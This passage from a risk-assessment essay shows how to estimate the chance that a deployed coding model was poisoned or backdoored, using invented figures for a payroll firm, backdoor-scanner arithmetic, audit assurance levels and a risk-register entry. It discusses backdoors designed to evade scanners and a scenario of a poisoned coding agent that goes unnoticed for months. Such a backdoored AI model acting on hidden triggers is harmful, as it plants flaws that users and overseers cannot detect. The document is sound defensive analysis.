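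These fraudsters only had to publish convincing web pages, which undermines the claim that such attacks take too much skill. They used no hidden backdoor, though, and may have been aiming mainly at human readers. The claim that such attacks are unprofitable is more plausible for lasting backdoors, which are a slow and uncertain way to earn money. An assessor should include criminals wherever a model handles payments or passwords, or writes code that does. Their likely methods are crude poisoning and stolen accounts.

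### How a change gets in and what it could do

The chance that an attack succeeds is easier to estimate in parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for attackers who misuse AI, estimating how often they attack, the chance that each stage works and the damage from each success. An assessor can treat poisoned data the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone publishes suitable poison this year, a 50% chance that the developer collects it, and a 20% chance that it survives the filters and training well enough to change the model. Multiplying these invented figures gives 2%. Each figure after the first has to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, because a document written to pass the filters is more likely to pass them than a random one.

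Without good records of past attacks, most of these figures have to come from experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, who said that few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one under assessment. The problem is worse for build integrity, so an assessor should not ask a model, or a closely related one, how likely it is that someone has compromised that model.

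A risk assessment should credit a safeguard only against attacks it has been tested against. For instance, a signature should get no credit against poisoned data. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also warns that provenance records do not establish that a model behaves safely.

Even a safeguard that sounds simple may need testing. Smith and Ingram describe how the Keras library added a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code. For compatibility, Keras still loaded the older, vulnerable code when a file came from an earlier version, so a firm with fully updated software could still open a malicious file. If nobody has tested a safeguard against the relevant attack, the assessor should give it no credit and record the missing test as work to do, because a generous guess would hide the gap.

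The consequences of a compromise depend on what the model is allowed to do and how many systems rely on it. A model that suggests code to a programmer can do less damage than one that releases code by itself. The same backdoor is worse in a model that thousands of companies use, because it can affect all of them at once. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a scenario set in 2028, in which a foreign state poisons a popular coding agent and the developer finds out nine months after release. By then nobody can tell which of the agent's code is safe, so companies and governments have to rewrite years of software. An estimate that counts only successful break-ins would miss the cost of checking and replacing good code.

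The assessor then records each input as a range. Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to combine the ranges. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. The spread is no more reliable than the ranges, but it shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out.

An assessment also needs an expiry condition, because each new training run is another opportunity for tampering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that certifications at its higher assurance levels lapse automatically after a material change. For build integrity, such changes include a new base model, a new data supplier, a compromised library, lost credentials, wider permissions for the model, and a newly published attack that gets past a safeguard the assessor relied on.

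### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A firm that sells payroll software downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on its own code and some public code, and uses it as a coding agent. "Harm" means that the agent puts a serious security flaw into the product and the flaw reaches customers. The assessor estimates the chance that each failure point leads to a compromised model within a year:

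| Failure point | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 2% |
| Base model | 1% |
| Training code | 0.5% |
| Software library | 0.1% |

If the four are independent, the chance that none of them compromises the model is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999, or 96.4%, so the chance of compromise is 3.6%.

The assessor also estimates a 0.1% yearly chance of harm from an intact model and a 10% chance from a compromised one:

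P(harm) = 0.964 × 0.001 + 0.036 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45%.

Nearly four-fifths of this total comes from the possibility that the model was compromised. Assuming the model was intact would have given 0.1%, less than a quarter of the total.

Now suppose the firm scans the model for backdoors. The scanner catches 60% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. Out of 10,000 such models, about 356 would be compromised, and the scanner would pass 142 of them. It would also pass about 9,162 of the 9,644 intact models. A model that passes therefore has a 142 in 9,304 chance of being compromised, or 1.5%. In general, if c is the chance of compromise before the scan, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is

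c(1 − d) ÷ [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − f)].

If the scanner catches only 10% of compromised models, a clean result leaves the chance of compromise almost unchanged, at 3.4%. This lower detection rate may be more realistic for an attack aimed at this firm, since a capable attacker can design a backdoor to evade a known scanner. An alarm would be more informative than a clean result, but even with the better scanner, only about 31% of flagged models would be compromised.

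The table shows how the total responds when one thing changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Chance of compromise | Yearly chance of harm | Share due to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.45% | 79% |
| All four entry estimates three times lower | 1.2% | 0.22% | 55% |
| All four entry estimates three times higher | 10.5% | 1.1% | 92% |
| Harm if compromised is 1% | 3.6% | 0.13% | 27% |
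| Harm if compromised is 50% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 95% |
| Clean scan, 60% detection | 1.5% | 0.25% | 61% |
| Clean scan, 10% detection | 3.4% | 0.43% | 78% |
| Engineers approve sensitive changes, which cuts harm if compromised to 2% | 3.6% | 0.17% | 42% |

The total is uncertain, but the firm can compare some safeguards more reliably. The approval rule removes four-fifths of the risk from compromise, while a clean result from the better scanner removes a little over half. The rule therefore reduces the risk more whether the chance of compromise is 1% or 10%, provided the firm is right about how well its engineers review code.

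The scan may also help less than the table suggests, because the compromises it misses are probably the more dangerous ones. Suppose half of all compromises are crude, with a 2% chance of harm, and half are careful, with an 18% chance. The average is still 10%. If the scanner catches every crude compromise and a fifth of the careful ones, it catches 60% overall, but every compromised model that passes has an 18% chance of causing harm. The total after a clean scan is then 0.37% rather than 0.25%.

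### When one cause affects several failure points

The example assumes that the four failure points are independent, which they rarely are. One stolen account might give an attacker access to both the training data and the code.

Assuming independence has a limited effect on the 3.6% figure. If the four kinds of compromise never happened together, the total would be the sum of the four estimates, which is also 3.6%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 2%, the largest single estimate. As long as the individual estimates are right, assuming independence slightly overstates the chance that at least one kind occurs.

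For safeguards, the same assumption of independence can make the risk look far too small. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the other nine add no protection to the first. The example is about methods for making AI systems safe in general, but the same arithmetic applies to filters, scanners and reviewers.

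In the payroll example, a second scanner with the same 60% detection rate would lower the chance of compromise from 1.5% to about 0.65% if the two made mistakes independently. If the second scanner missed exactly the same models as the first, the chance would stay at 1.5%. A weaker scanner that caught only 30% of compromised models, but independently of the first, would lower it to 1.1%. The firm would do better to buy the weaker scanner than a stronger one that misses the same models as the first.

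Shared blind spots are especially likely when AI does most of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. For the payroll firm, even a review by a different model may therefore deserve little separate credit if the two models are similar.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how nuclear plant operators choose safety equipment with different designs or from different manufacturers, so that one unknown fault does not disable every layer. A model developer could similarly use a scanner from an outside company and reviewers who do not rely on the developer's own model. The comparison is limited because AI systems can fail in many more ways than reactors, and it is harder to estimate how often their safeguards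 fail.

An assessor cannot realistically estimate every connection between inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. It is more practical to look for the few causes that could defeat several safeguards and give each its own row. Suppose there is a further 1% chance that someone steals an administrator's account, alters the model and makes the scanner report a clean result. Adding this row raises the chance of compromise by about a quarter before the scan, from 3.6% to 4.5%, and by more than two-thirds after a clean result from the better scanner, from 1.5% to 2.6%.

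### What published estimates cover

Published research does not yet provide real values to replace the invented ones above. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) gives a method for converting AI threats into expected financial losses, so that a company can decide how much money to hold in reserve. Huwyler calls poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk but does not say how low the frequency is. He also classified 133 reported AI incidents, of which seven (5%) involved the supply chain. Converting that share into a yearly probability would require knowing how many AI systems are in use and how many attacks went unreported.

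Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, comes closer to estimating consequences. He simulated 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks, assumed that an attacker had compromised one supplier, and tracked the losses from bank to bank. The average loss was about 8.3 times as high when the supplier was one of the most critical as when it was a middling one, although its criticality score was only about 3.1 times as high. This supports judging consequences by reach, because losses may grow faster than a supplier's criticality.

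However, the data were synthetic, and Leytes states that no result is a forecast for a real institution. The simulation also treats a backdoor, a data theft and a service outage alike, and lets suppliers recover once they deploy a patch. A bank would notice an outage at once, but a backdoor might distort its lending decisions for weeks before anyone knew to patch it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models how much AI adds to the harm that cyberattackers cause, and examines which factors contribute most to the uncertainty. An assessor could borrow its methods, but its figures cover the use of a working model to attack others and don't include tampering with the model itself.

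### The case against such numbers

Because the formula's inputs are guesses, its result is also a guess. Jackson and colleagues, two of whom (Krystal Jackson and Malcolm Murray) have led work on quantitative risk models, say that most current models assume independent inputs without good reason, and that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. There is also no good way to check the results. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the result a lot. If both the entry estimates and the harm from a compromised model could be three times too high or too low, the total in the payroll example could lie anywhere from 0.14% to 3.2%.

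*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that assigning probabilities to events requires knowing what the events are, and that many of the ways AI could cause harm have not occurred to anyone. People also tend to predict future disasters from those they have already seen. The list of failure points in a build would therefore omit any attack through a route nobody has thought of, and the total risk estimate would be too low. The assessor can add a row for unknown routes, but has little to base its probability on.

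*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simple risk scores can encourage "premature closure", where people stop discussing a risk too early because they have a single figure for it. For example, a manager who sees 0.45% may never ask where the 2% for data came from.

These are good reasons to distrust the total, but a firm that deploys the agent without an estimate is still guessing that the risk is low enough. Huwyler argues that the usual alternative, a grid that rates likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, produces arbitrary and inconsistent results. With numbers, a colleague can at least dispute one input and see whether the decision would change.

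Jackson and colleagues suggest a sensible limit on how such estimates are used. Two risk models can give very different figures for the expected damage and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, so an assessor can use rough numbers to choose between a scan and an approval rule. But a risk model covers only the scenarios someone has listed, so its total is better understood as a lower bound. The numbers are therefore much weaker support for a claim that the risk is below an official threshold.

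### Alternatives to a single estimate

Scenario analysis starts with a detailed story of how an attack could happen. At the payroll firm, an attacker might use a contractor's stolen login to replace one file of training examples, and the agent trained on that file might then weaken the product's login checks for only one large customer. The team would ask who could have noticed at each step and which record would show the change. This can reveal a missing safeguard before anyone has estimated a probability.

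Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write scenarios and insurance underwriters to independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They base this method on a US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the two groups separate is sensible, because someone who has just written a vivid scenario may overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot eliminate the underlying uncertainty.

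A second alternative is to grade the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers:

| Level | What auditors can see of the build | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Company statements about training | Most of the build, including that nobody is hiding anything |
| 2, moderate | Samples of training logs and some training data | Everything outside the samples, and that the company is not deceiving them |
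| 3, high | All models, the training data and detailed logs | That the monitoring works and the hardware is sound |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and verified hardware, with surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

Level 1 might cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the paper judged level 1 achievable and level 4 infeasible. The levels are useful because they show what the auditor has not checked. But they mainly measure how hard it is for a company to deceive its auditors, and an honest company can still train on poisoned data. Even at level 3, auditors could miss unknown problems in open-source code that the whole industry uses.

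*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of development separately and gives the whole system the rating of its weakest stage. A stage that assessors cannot examine properly gets the lowest rating. Under this rule, the payroll firm's excellent records of its own fine-tuning could not make up for an undocumented base model. The rule is sound, but it gives the firm no credit for improving any stage except the weakest, and the rating does not indicate how likely harm is.

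The most cautious approach is to assume that the model is compromised. This sets P(compromised) to 1, so the payroll firm's chance of harm is 10% without the approval rule and 2% with it. The firm doesn't have to guess how often attackers succeed and can focus on what it can safely let the agent do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend designing for a possibly compromised model by monitoring it in real time, limiting its autonomy and isolating it from other systems. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other.

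This assumption suits decisions where the harm would be intolerable, such as giving a model control of weapons or a power grid. Applying it everywhere would rule out many useful systems because of attacks that may be very unlikely. The assessor must also estimate what a compromised model would do, which is difficult.

The approaches work well together. The payroll firm could use a few scenarios to find gaps, and the worst-case assumption to set limits on what the agent may do. Rough numbers would help it choose between safeguards, and a note on the evidence behind those numbers would show how far to trust them.

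### A sample risk-register entry

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, who is responsible for them and what the organisation has decided to do about them. The entry below covers the payroll firm's agent, and its figures and test results are invented. The range for harm is wide partly because fifty planted flaws are too few to estimate the reviewers' success rate precisely.

| Field | Entry |
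|---|---|
| Risk | The coding agent puts a serious security flaw into the payroll product because someone compromised the model |
| Scope | Current version of the agent, for the next 12 months |
| Failure points | Fine-tuning data 2%, base model 1%, training code 0.5%, library 0.1% |
| Likely attackers | Criminals with a stolen account; an employee with write access; a state that compromised the base model |
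| Chance of compromise | 3.6% a year (range 1.2% to 10.5%) |
| Harm if intact | 0.1% a year, from ordinary tests and past defects |
| Harm if compromised | 10% without safeguards; 2% with them (range 0.6% to 6%) |
| Safeguard credited | An engineer approves every change to login, payment and encryption code. In a trial, reviewers found 40 of 50 planted flaws |
| Safeguards not credited | Backdoor scan, because nobody has tested it on an attack designed to evade it; code review by the same base model |
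| Evidence about the build | Signed records for the fine-tuning; only the supplier's description for the base model |
| Shared cause | One administrator account can change the data, the code and the scan results. The figures leave this out |
| Residual risk | About 0.17% a year (range 0.11% to 0.7%) |
| Decision | Allow the agent to propose changes but not to release them. Split the administrator account before deployment |
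| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Reopen if | The base model, data supplier or agent's permissions change; a library or account is compromised; reviewers miss more than 10 of 50 flaws in a repeat trial; or a new attack defeats the approval rule |
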